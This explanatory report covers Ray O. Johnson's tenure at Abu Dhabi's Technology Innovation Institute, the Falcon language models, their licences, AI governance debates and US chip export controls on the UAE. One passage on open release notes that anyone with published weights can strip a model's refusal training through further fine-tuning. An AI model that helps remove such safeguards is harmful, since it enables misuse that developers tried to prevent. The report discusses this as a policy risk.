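# Ray O. Johnson on the UAE's AI Ambitions and AI Governance

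## Who is Ray O. Johnson, and how did he describe the UAE's plan to become an AI power?

Ray O. Johnson is an American electrical engineer and executive. From August 2021 to May 2024 he was the first chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi government's applied research institute. Abu Dhabi is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and contains its capital. Under Johnson, TII built Falcon, a family of large language models that rather suddenly made the country known as a producer of AI. A large language model, such as the kind ChatGPT runs on, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and so produce language.

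Johnson's statements about AI are few and mostly short. His interviews tended to be about the whole institute, covering AI alongside quantum computers, landmine-detecting radar and crash-proof materials.

He came to the job from running very large engineering organisations in the defence industry, rather than from AI research. He joined the US Air Force in 1975, took a doctorate at the Air Force Institute of Technology in 1993, and retired from the military in 1996. After posts at smaller defence contractors, he became chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, the American arms and aerospace company. There he managed more than 72,000 people on over 4,000 programmes, according to his official biography, Technology Innovation Institute's *Dr. Ray O. Johnson*. He then invested in start-ups as an operating partner at the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners.

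On 21 May 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) announced that Najwa Aaraj, who had been chief researcher of its cryptography and robotics centres, would succeed Johnson. He has since become senior adviser to the president of Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi, and works with Bessemer again.

### Who decided what

TII does research for the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which Abu Dhabi created in 2020 to direct its research and development. A second body, ASPIRE, handles the council's business development and programme management. Fast Company Middle East's *Dr.Ray O.Johnson* lists Johnson as ASPIRE's chief executive too. A third body, VentureOne, takes prototypes from the laboratory to the market.

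Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, was above all three. When the Technology Innovation Institute announced Johnson's appointment, it gave him the task of shaping its strategic direction. Al Bannai's remarks in the same announcement sound more operational. He spoke of Johnson growing a team of about 375, meeting the objectives of the work already under way, and using his contacts.

Falcon became famous because Al Bannai decided to release it openly. An open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can run and change the model. Its makers often call this "open source". TIME's 2024 profile of Al Bannai reports that he put the models online for free because he thought that, if they were as good as internal tests showed, they would raise the UAE's credibility and attract talent. TIME's account of the decision does not mention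 Johnson.

Johnson is hard to find in the other Falcon documents as well. When the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) launched Falcon 180B, its largest model, the statement quoted Al Bannai and Ebtesam Almazrouei, who led the AI unit. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper, lists fourteen authors, and Johnson is not one of them. He may well have had a say in private, but there is no sign that he set the policy, and his public statements about Falcon are best read as those of the head of an institute presenting its work.

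### The economic argument

Johnson made his main case for the plan in an interview, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Science, Research and Deep Tech are Leading the Wave of Innovation*. It dates from the autumn of 2023, after the launch of Falcon 180B in September and before the COP28 climate summit opened in Dubai at the end of November. "Deep tech" is technology that comes out of scientific research and not just out of a new use for existing software. The questions jump about and Johnson never sets his argument out in order, but the pieces do fit together:

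1. Economies live off old research. The location services in a phone go back to the work of space scientists in the 1950s, and without such advances productivity would stagnate.
2. Governments have the resources and the regulatory power to support research. Companies have the technical expertise. Each needs the other.
3. The UAE had been diversifying its economy for over two decades when it founded ATRC in 2020. The new bodies drew experts from abroad and gave Emirati scientists research careers at home.
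4. Talent, investors, partners and good projects, once they are in one place, make the country credible as a research hub.
5. The projects produce intellectual property and further value inside the country, and developers turn models like Falcon into businesses.

Decent evidence supports steps three and four. Johnson's official biography lists 1,153 staff of 81 nationalities, 1,179 publications and 53 patents at an institute that opened in November 2020. Step five is the one that would make the country richer, but Johnson gives no figures for it, such as revenue, the number of companies or a share of the economy. He says the commitment to a knowledge economy has already produced benefits, but the examples he gives are the researchers and partnerships that the money paid for, not economic gains.

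His GPS example also slightly weakens his argument, because the United States paid for GPS and the whole world uses it, including the UAE. A country that funds research does not automatically keep the returns, and open release lets more of them go abroad, since a developer in Bangalore can build a business on Falcon as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. The UAE still keeps the people and the reputation, which are the two things Al Bannai wanted from the release. So the argument supports recruiting scientists better than it supports replacing oil revenue, at least until an organization in Abu Dhabi starts selling something. ATRC set up a company, AI71, to do that in November 2023.

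Johnson had made much the same argument before, but not about AI. His cover interview in the May issue (no. 180) of CEO Middle East (2022) has the same elements: a research hub, the world's best scientists, intellectual property, a knowledge economy, and VentureOne to bring results to market. He calls human capital the most important ingredient and promises researchers "bureaucracy-free funding". TII then had nearly 200 papers and 270 researchers, including 115 Emiratis on a training programme that sent them to foreign universities for higher degrees and then brought them back.

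He also lists TII's ten research fields, which range from quantum computing to propulsion and alternative energy and do not include AI. Asked which future technologies excited him most, he told CEO Middle East about a quantum computer, an impact laboratory, a cryptography library and a self-driving racing car. The car is the closest he comes to AI. By the autumn of 2023, "AI and digital science" was one of the ten fields, and Johnson was saying that TII had seen AI coming "earlier than anyone else in the region". The claim has some support, because TII released Noor, an Arabic language model, in 2022. But according to Almazrouei and colleagues, work on Falcon's software began only in August 2022, and training began that December. Johnson's economic argument was already complete when Falcon arrived, and he added it as the best example yet.

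The federal government did have a plan specifically for AI. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, described it in Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* in September 2023 as a national strategy running to 2031, with bets on everything from core research to making AI hardware. The aim was to become the main technology supplier to countries that cannot build AI themselves. Johnson does not mention this plan to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, where he cites the Abu Dhabi Economic Vision 2030, a government programme for the whole economy. He saw being good at AI as one result of being good at research, while Al Olama described an export business.

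### "The world's most powerful AI model"

At the end of that interview, Johnson lists TII's achievements. The last, "Falcon 180B, the world's most powerful AI model", is his boldest statement about AI and can be checked.

The number in a Falcon model's name is its count of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Falcon 40B, which TII released in May 2023, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took more than fifteen times as much compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI). Almazrouei and colleagues put the figures at 43,500 petaflop-days for Falcon 180B and 2,800 for Falcon 40B. A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second. On their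 own combined score, Falcon 180B did modestly better, with 70.3 against 67.1.

Both models topped a ranking run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Falcon 40B took first place from Meta's LLaMA, according to *Falcon Ascends*. KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023) gives Falcon 180B's later score as 68.74, against 67.35 for LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. TII said Falcon 180B had taken four times as much compute as Llama 2.

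Only open models could enter that ranking. The best models of 2023 were closed, so first place could not show that Falcon 180B was the most powerful model in the world. TII's own launch statement was careful on the point. Its headline said "Most Powerful Open LLM", and the text placed the model just behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The technical paper went further and counted Falcon 180B among the three best language models anywhere, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large, but it too put GPT-4 ahead on all four tests it used to compare them:

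| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |

Falcon 180B and GPT-4 score nearly the same on Winogrande. On MMLU, the broadest of the four benchmarks, Falcon 180B is barely better than GPT-3.5, the older model behind the original ChatGPT, and sixteen points behind GPT-4. The ARC comparison is slightly unfair to Falcon, which was given two worked examples before answering, while the OpenAI models were given twenty-five. That difference would not explain gaps this large on every benchmark.

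The claim to a place in the top three is more defensible. Falcon 180B averaged 77.1 across a set of older language tests, compared with 77.5 for PaLM 2 Large, though it did clearly worse on two of them. Almazrouei and colleagues warn that small changes in how a tester words a question can change such scores considerably. A claim to first place is harder to defend, because GPT-4 led the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI for roughly a year from March 2023, the longest lead any model has had, and Johnson gave his interview in the middle of that period.

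The statement was false as printed, but adding the word "open" would have made it true that September. Earlier in the magazine's excerpts, Johnson calls both Falcons open source and mentions the leaderboard, so he may have left the word out by mistake, or an editor may have cut it.

### Falcon in 2026

Falcon models have mostly become smaller since Johnson left. In 2024 Al Bannai told TIME that he was working on a larger model to compete with models like OpenAI's GPT-4o, but in 2026 TII has promoted smaller ones. Aaraj now argues for efficiency, and in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* she describes the approach as "architectural innovation, not just bigger models". Small models need less memory and energy, which suits governments and companies without much compute.

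The main example is Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model from January 2026 that is good for its size of seven billion parameters. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) reported that it scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems for American school students. VentureBeat compared this with 99.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in separate tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On version 4.0 of that firm's Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests, Falcon H1R 7B scored 16, according to TII's own page. When that version came out, the best open model, the Chinese GLM-4.7, scored 42, and the best model of any kind scored 51.

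The gap has probably grown. By June 2026 the leading open model was GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Because the index was revised, that score can't be compared directly with Falcon's 16. A single test, Humanity's Last Exam, allows a rough comparison. On its expert-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 40%, while TII reports 11.1% for Falcon H1R 7B.

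GLM-5.2 is also about a hundred times larger, which arguably makes the comparison unfair, though size explains less of the difference in scores than it used to. In August, Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, another open model from China, had scored 52 on the index. It has fewer parameters than Falcon 40B, from 2023.

TII can still claim to lead in Arabic. According to Aaraj's interview with Computer Weekly, Falcon-H1 Arabic tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. Al Bayan's newspaper report *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes three more models that TII added in October 2026: one that turns speech into text, one that reads Arabic documents, and Falcon-Emirati, a seven-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect. TII says that Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the dialect and its idioms, heritage and poetry, and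 that this was higher than any other open model TII tried.

Aaraj presented these as a contribution to sovereign AI, a country's ability to build or run AI under its own control, including its data, models and hardware. Al Bannai said having such capabilities at home leaves the UAE free to set its own priorities. Johnson did not talk about AI this way in either of his interviews, though he used the word "sovereign" in 2022 to describe the cryptography library.

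Falcon is now one of several AI model families developed in Abu Dhabi. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 V2, a 70-billion-parameter open model, in December 2025, along with its training data and code, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. In September 2026 the university released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. Falcon also faces competition in Arabic from Jais 3, which the university developed with the Abu Dhabi company Inception42. Jais 3 specialises in Arabic dialects, according to Arafa (2026) in *Talking your language*.

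## What did he say about regulation, open release and international cooperation?

Johnson expected AI regulation to come and trusted governments to be responsible about it, but he also thought people would find ways to misuse AI whatever the rules. In his known public statements, he did not back any particular rule. He was clearer about open release, which he believed would make AI development more transparent and accountable.

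### Regulation

His most direct remarks on regulation appeared in NextTech, a series in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The magazine asked him about the ethics of adopting new technologies quickly and printed four sentences of his reply. He said that AI's effect on society was still in its early days and that it would be "interesting to see the kinds of regulations that come down". He noted that Elon Musk and others had called for regulation, and added that, whatever the rules, "there are always opportunities for misuse of things".

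The piece is undated but probably appeared between autumn 2023 and May 2024, because it calls Johnson TII's chief executive and links to the magazine's report on its NextTech Summit, which the news site Zawya dates to 20 September 2023. TII was the summit's presenting partner, so this was a friendly setting.

Johnson's remark about misuse is true of every technology and gives little guidance on policy. Someone could use it to argue for light regulation, since determined people will get round the rules anyway, or for keeping the most capable models away from the public, since rules alone won't stop misuse, but Johnson made neither argument.

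Johnson had been more optimistic a few months earlier. In *Innovating toward a responsible AI future*, an article for the Times of Israel's blogs, he wrote that the dystopia of 1980s science-fiction films "still seems far-fetched". He thought it unlikely because modern governments were approaching AI responsibly. The article probably dates from June 2023, because it says Falcon 40B was launched the previous month.

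Johnson gave the example of Israel, where the government had formed working groups to inform a national policy, officials often discussed AI with businesspeople, and principles for responsible AI research had been published in late 2022. He thought other countries could copy this. But these measures are consultation or guidance, not binding rules, so they are weak evidence that governments will keep AI safe. His argument is also slightly at odds with his NextTech remark, because if misuse is always possible whatever the rules, a responsible attitude in government can't be the only defence. He may have meant that governments would prevent disasters but not every small abuse, though he did not say so.

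### Partners abroad

In the Israeli article, Johnson also encouraged Israeli colleagues to learn about Falcon 40B and build on it. The UAE and Israel had established diplomatic relations only in 2020, and he hoped that AI research would deepen their academic ties. He did not name a joint project, partner university or budget.

The article's sentence about Falcon's ranking matches, almost word for word, one in Technology Innovation Institute's press release of 31 May, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023). In both, Falcon ranks first on the Hugging Face leaderboard, ahead of Meta's LLaMA and Stability AI's StableLM. In the article, but not in his interviews, he cites the UAE's national AI strategy for 2031 to show that both countries take AI research seriously.

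At the NextTech Summit he described cooperation more bluntly. ATRC aimed to demonstrate new technology in fields such as defence, transport and food, and then look for commercial partners. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Is the Middle East ready for the AI Revolution?*, he wanted other countries to "bring their solutions here" and establish a presence in the UAE. Attracting foreign partners was part of his research-hub argument, and is a normal aim for a government institute. Johnson did not discuss a different kind of cooperation, in which countries agree on limits for AI or test dangerous models together.

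### The case for open release

Johnson argued for open release in the autumn 2023 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He said that everyone involved in AI must make sure people use it responsibly, and that TII contributed by publishing its models: "By open-sourcing our models, we encourage transparency and accountability in AI development". In his view, developers around the world could then help improve Falcon and build ethical considerations into it.

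He gave no example of an outsider finding a fault in Falcon or of TII fixing one, so his claim depends on what TII published and on what terms.

The terms changed several times:

| Date and model | Commercial use | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, first Falcon models | With TII's permission, and royalties | Users had to apply |
| 31 May 2023, Falcon 40B | Free | Very few (the standard Apache 2.0 licence) |
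| September 2023, Falcon 180B | Free in most cases | No hosting without permission; acceptable-use policy |
| May 2024, Falcon 2 11B | Free | Acceptable-use policy |
| December 2024, Falcon 3 | Free | Acceptable-use policy |

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) warned in the first of these, its *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (2023), that the terms differed from those of other "open source" licences. According to *Falcon Ascends*, TII wanted 10% from commercial applications that earned more than $1 million. TII dropped this demand before the end of the month, and Falcon 40B became open source in the sense programmers usually mean, at least in its licensing.

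Falcon 180B's licence was not open source. A company could build the model into its own product for free, but it needed TII's permission to offer the model itself to customers as an online service, as cloud companies do. Johnson called both models open source that autumn, but this was true only of the smaller one. TII dropped the hosting rule in the month Johnson left, with its *Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0* (2024).

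It kept the acceptable-use policy. The version for Falcon 3, Technology Innovation Institute's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), bans breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information to hurt people, and defaming or harassing others. Few people would object to these bans, but the institute can change the policy at any time, and users have to keep checking the web page to make sure they still comply.

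The definitions in these licences are harder to reconcile with Johnson's claim than the restrictions are. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) defines "source" as the form people would want for making changes, including software code and training datasets. It defines "object" as what is produced from the source, including a trained model. TII says it released Falcon 180B "in Object form only", so by its own definitions it did not release the source.

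### How much can outsiders see?

In September 2025, the Dutch-funded OSAI Index graded how much of a later Falcon model, Falcon-H1 34B, TII had made public. According to its entry, *Falcon*, TII had published the weights, described its hardware in a technical paper and documented the model thoroughly. But TII had released only a small sample of the main training data, and the reviewers found no training code and did not count the licence as open. For the training data, they relied on TII's description of its earlier Falcon models, so that part of the entry may be out of date.

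Published weights are still very useful. A researcher who has them can run any test on the model, look for bias, or study its internal workings, without asking TII or worrying that TII will change the model halfway through. OpenAI and Google do not allow this with their closed models. But the researcher can't find out why the model behaves as it does. For example, if someone suspects that Falcon was trained on a benchmark's questions, which would inflate its score, they can rarely tell from the weights alone, but probably could from the training data.

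TII could have published more, because another institute in Abu Dhabi has done so. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released its K2 Horizon models with their training data and code, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Johnson's argument about transparency fits K2 Horizon better than Falcon.

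His claim about accountability is weaker. Outsiders who test a model can embarrass its developer, which is a kind of accountability. But the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) provides Falcon "as is", accepts almost no liability for damage, and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose. These terms are normal for open-source software licences, but they mean that the person who downloaded the model, rather than TII, is mostly responsible when something goes wrong.

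### What TII can't take back

The licences are also "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Even if TII could revoke them, it couldn't delete copies from other people's computers. Developers had downloaded Falcon models more than 43 million times by early 2024, according to *Newly launched Falcon Foundation wants to boost the development of open-source AI*, published by the GFCC, an international federation of competitiveness councils to which TII belongs. One developer can account for many downloads. If someone found a dangerous flaw in Falcon, TII could publish a better version but couldn't make anyone switch to it.

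Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training. Anyone with the weights can remove this safeguard with a little more training, and the developer may never find out. TII also publishes "base" versions of Falcon, such as Falcon-H1-34B-Base, which have little to remove because they have not gone through the stage at which developers normally add refusals. TII's acceptable-use policy bans certain uses of the model but does not ban removing its safeguards.

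By publishing Falcon's weights, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) gives up the power to suspend people who run the model on their own machines. Users of its Falcon phone app, under terms that took effect in November 2025, need an account and must not try to bypass the app's safety systems, and TII may suspend anyone it believes poses a risk.

But this permanence is also a selling point. A company with its own copy of Falcon can't lose it overnight because the developer withdraws it or changes the price, as can happen with a closed model. Organisations that run the model themselves can also keep their data in-house, which matters a great deal to hospitals and governments.

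For Falcon, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the danger. The models were never the most capable in the world, and by 2026 several open models from China were far ahead of them, so a criminal would have little reason to choose Falcon. This is a decent defence of TII's decision, but Johnson didn't give it, and it weakens as the models improve. If TII released a model that gave real help to someone building a weapon, transparency would not make up for being unable to withdraw it. Johnson knew that misuse was always possible, but in his published remarks he didn't connect this with TII's open releases.

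### The Falcon Foundation

On 13 February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, TII launched a non-profit organisation to support open models, beginning with Falcon, and promised it $300 million (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024). In the announcement, Johnson invited supporters of open source in any country "to join us".

According to GFCC, professors could join as "ambassadors" and receive money and computing power for research with Falcon, while companies and other organisations could form a consortium to work on particular problems. One early project, with universities in the United States, Canada and China, aimed to use Falcon in DNA sequencing to predict people's health risks.

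Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* compared the plan to the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system that runs much of the internet. It described the Abu Dhabi government as a natural first customer and reported that Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed memoranda about Falcon at the summit. But it argued that Falcon would need leading technology and the support of large technology suppliers. Falcon no longer has leading technology, except perhaps in Arabic.

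The comparison with Linux has another weakness. Many competing companies fund the Linux Foundation, so no single company controls it. The Falcon Foundation began with money and models from one government institute, TII. TII promised "cooperative decision-making among the contributors", but the licence it issued ten months later gives the foundation no role, and TII still writes the acceptable-use policy.

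It is unclear how much of the $300 million the foundation has spent since then, or on what. Most public accounts of the foundation date from around its launch. It may have been active since, but there is little evidence that Johnson's invitation led to anything.

### The round table

At the same summit, Johnson took part in a closed-door discussion of how to govern AI. The World Governments Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable* lists him as a speaker, along with Al Bannai, Al Olama, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Palantir's Alexander Karp, Meta's Yann LeCun and several government ministers. The UAE's AI office later published a white paper about the discussion, *Towards a Future of Responsible AI*.

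Its main argument is that regulating how people use AI is more practical than regulating how developers build it. The delegates based this on how language models work. One delegate explained that a chess player has about 30 possible moves, while a language model ranks about 30,000 possible next words before choosing one. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it ranks words again, and the result is not a true account of its reasons. Lawmakers therefore can't expect a developer to trace each answer back to a piece of training data. The delegates said governments should rely on existing law where they can. They also said developers should release AI openly "wherever and whenever possible", because openness about how they build a model is the most transparency anyone can hope for.

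The last step is incomplete, because openness about how a developer built a model requires the data and the code, and an "open" model like Falcon comes without most of them. The same problem affects the delegates' favourite comparison, to Linux, which they pointed out became safe and reliable without strict regulation. Programmers can find bugs in Linux by reading its source code, but nobody can read Falcon's 180 billion parameters that way.

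Some of the optimism is also outdated. Delegates thought there was nothing to fear from AI because language models could not reason or plan, but developers now sell models specifically for reasoning, and TII publishes one itself.

Delegates did worry about misuse. They said that "bad actors" move faster than others and ignore the law, and that heavy regulation would drive honest developers to countries with fewer rules. One suggestion was a new industry to verify models and measure their risks. The UAE government does not link any opinion to a named delegate, and Johnson appears only in the list of participants, so it is unclear which of these views Johnson shared. The concern about misuse resembles his remark that misuse is possible under any rules, but much of the technical argument resembles what LeCun was saying in public at the time.

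Official language had become more urgent by May 2025, a year after he left. *Tech rules must be as ambitious as the technology itself* (2025), an opinion article in The National, uses "we" for the institutions behind Falcon, so it is probably close to ATRC's position. It warns that innovation is outpacing regulation and that accepting this could leave power "unaccountable". In 2023 Johnson had found it reassuring that governments were already behaving responsibly, but the article calls for them to catch up and for the UAE to help shape global governance along with poorer countries. The position on open release had changed little, and the article cites Falcon and its foundation as proof of good intentions, much as Johnson did. Neither Johnson nor the article names any rule that AI developers should have to follow.

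## How independent could the UAE's AI be, given its reliance on American chips?

Johnson made his one known statement about computing power on 25 May 2023, when TII announced that it was opening Falcon 40B to researchers and businesses. TII invited developers to propose uses for the model and offered those with the best proposals an investment in the form of computing power for training. Johnson called computing power "the new fuel that drives technological innovation", according to CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source “Falcon 40B”* (2023), and said the offer would let developers push their projects further.

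The UAE exports oil, but it has to buy its fuel for AI from abroad. American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips, and *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley, 2024) cites an estimate that one Taiwanese company makes 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds. Six months after Johnson, Al Bannai also compared something to fuel, but it was something the UAE does own. He called the country's data "the fuel in the AI era" (quoted in Cabral, *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*).

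### Renting from Amazon

TII rented the chips that trained Falcon. It trained Falcon 40B on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, as Amazon announced in CXO Insight Middle East's *Falcon 40B Takes Flight* (2023). For Falcon 180B, it rented up to 4,096. Almazrouei and colleagues explain that renting cost less than a dedicated supercomputer. To save more money, they chose the version of the A100 with less memory and accepted connections between chips that ran at a quarter of the best available speed.

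TII rented its machines from Amazon, which did not tell it how they were wired together, so TII's engineers measured the speed of the connections and worked out the layout themselves. Each time they restarted the training, they got a new set of machines they couldn't identify, which kept them from keeping a list of the faulty ones. They coped with these problems, but they controlled very little below the level of their own software.

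A rough calculation shows how much computing power they needed:

1. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For Falcon 180B, 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^24 operations.
2. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision TII used, so 4,096 of them can do about 1.3 × 10^18.
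3. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the cluster does about 6.4 × 10^17 useful operations a second.
4. Dividing the first figure by the third gives 5.9 million seconds, or about 68 days.

The assumption of 50% is reasonable. Almazrouei reports in *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model* that TII reached 166 trillion operations a second per chip, or 53% of the maximum, in a test on 256 chips. Larger clusters tend to be less efficient, and at 40% the training would take 86 days. KDnuggets gives a total of roughly seven million chip-hours, or 71 days on 4,096 chips. The actual training must have taken longer, because TII enlarged the cluster during training and was using only 3,136 chips around June 2023.

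TII had the engineers and data to build a much larger model than Falcon 40B, but training it on the 384 chips used for Falcon 40B would have taken two years. TII could build the larger model in 2023 only because an American company rented it ten times as many chips.

### AI71

ATRC launched AI71 on 28 November 2023 to sell products based on Falcon. Reports of the launch quote Al Bannai, and there is no known comment from Johnson, so the claims about AI71 are ATRC's rather than his.

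AI71's main offer was self-hosting, which lets customers run the model on their own computers. Al Bannai said AI71's customers would hand over their most sensitive data for analysis, and he wanted to "bring back control to the owner of the data". He named medicine, law, education and government as the first markets. According to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company*, the first three products were RAZI71 for doctors, LAW71 for lawyers and ASK71 for schools, and AI71 promised to keep the existing Falcon models open.

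Middle East AI News also gave a political reason for AI71: countries that use closed American models risk always depending on the United States for AI. But Amazon, one of AI71's seven launch partners, was to supply computing power.

The partnership has since grown. In May 2025 Amazon (2025) announced that AI71's products were on sale in its online marketplace, that AI71 would develop new products with its help, and that the latest Falcon models would soon join its Bedrock service, where customers pay for what they use and don't need many chips of their own. Chiara Marcati, an AI71 executive, said the partnership would help the company expand abroad. She is probably right, since few businesses want to run a data centre, but customers who use Falcon through Amazon are not hosting it themselves.

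### What self-hosting secures

An organisation that wants to control its AI has to control at least four things, and self-hosting does not secure all of them:

| Layer | Does self-hosting secure it? | Who else has power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | Nobody, if the organisation's own security is good |
| Model | Yes, for the version it has downloaded | TII, which decides whether to release a better one |
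| Data centre | Only if the organisation has its own | A cloud company such as Amazon, if it rents |
| Chip supply | No | Chip companies and the US government |

Self-hosting does much less for the UAE as a country than for a single hospital or ministry, because the country wants to train new models as well as run existing ones. Training Falcon 180B took thousands of chips. According to Almazrouei and colleagues, running it typically takes eight A100s, and the smallest Falcon model of 2023 runs on a laptop.

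Chips also differ from fuel in that using them doesn't consume them, which helps the UAE. If the United States stopped selling chips, those already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. But Dent and Rumley point out that advanced chips need replacement or maintenance every few years, which gives the United States lasting influence over anyone who buys them. TII's recent preference for small models reduces the number of chips it needs but doesn't change where they come from.

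### How chip controls reached the Gulf

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop China from getting the chips through other countries. Companies then needed a licence to ship the most advanced chips to the Gulf states.

American officials worried most about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company that is separate from TII. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had signed a deal with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in an earlier job, and at G42 he signed one with BGI Genomics, which the Pentagon later blacklisted as a Chinese military company. G42 had also owned a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that the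 Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned of the alleged transfer in 2022, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). G42 has consistently denied that companies in China had access to its proprietary information.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the chairman of a congressional committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on its Entity List of organisations subject to the strictest export controls. Xiao had already said in December that G42 "cannot work with both sides", and in February its investment arm announced that it had sold all its Chinese investments. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

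G42's break with China was less complete than it looked. Dent and Rumley cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoun, would take over G42's Chinese investments. But G42 did build new data centres with Western hardware, ban Chinese nationals from entering and hire US government contractors to inspect the defences. By September 2024 it had begun to receive Nvidia's H100 chips, the successors to the A100.

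Johnson led TII until May 2024. The licence rules of October 2023 and G42's turn away from China both came while he was there, but the main decisions about the UAE's access to chips came after he left. He made no known public statement about chip controls, China or American concerns about the UAE, and his career in the American defence industry and his work for Abu Dhabi are not enough to infer his views.

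The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that many of them, including the UAE, could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the older licence requirements remained.

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that month, and the two governments announced a data-centre campus planned to use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 leads the project with American partners. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI as its main customer. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, published by the UAE Embassy, says the first 200 megawatts will be ready in 2026.

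In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. With 35,000, it could still repeat the training of Falcon 180B in about a day, if a GB300 does about eight times as much work as an A100 and G42 used its chips as efficiently as TII used Amazon's. By July 2026 only a first batch, of undisclosed size, had arrived, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

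### The loosening of 2026

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries with the easiest access to American technology, alongside NATO members and other close allies. The UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, no longer need licences for AI chips. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) adds that the UAE is the only member of the group that doesn't belong to any of the international export control agreements. As a government institute, TII can presumably buy chips without a licence too.

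Four months later, the United States tightened its rules in a different way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres everywhere, including those in the UAE.

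The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000, so the threshold is roughly 2,400 A100s. The cluster that trained Falcon 180B would exceed it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

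### Should the United States supply the UAE?

Supporters of controls worry that China will use the UAE to get computing power it can't buy directly. Chinese companies can rent chips over the internet, without smuggling any. Just Security argued in July that the old licences had limited this kind of access, and that the limits ended with them. The November rule addresses much of this concern, but it still allows Chinese companies to rent smaller amounts of computing power, and it depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

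A second argument for controls is that they give the United States bargaining power. Dent and Rumley recommended that it refuse licences by default and grant them to countries that accept strict safeguards, partly to influence those countries' relations with China. By July 2026 the United States had given up most of this leverage over the UAE. Just Security found that the United States had received no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

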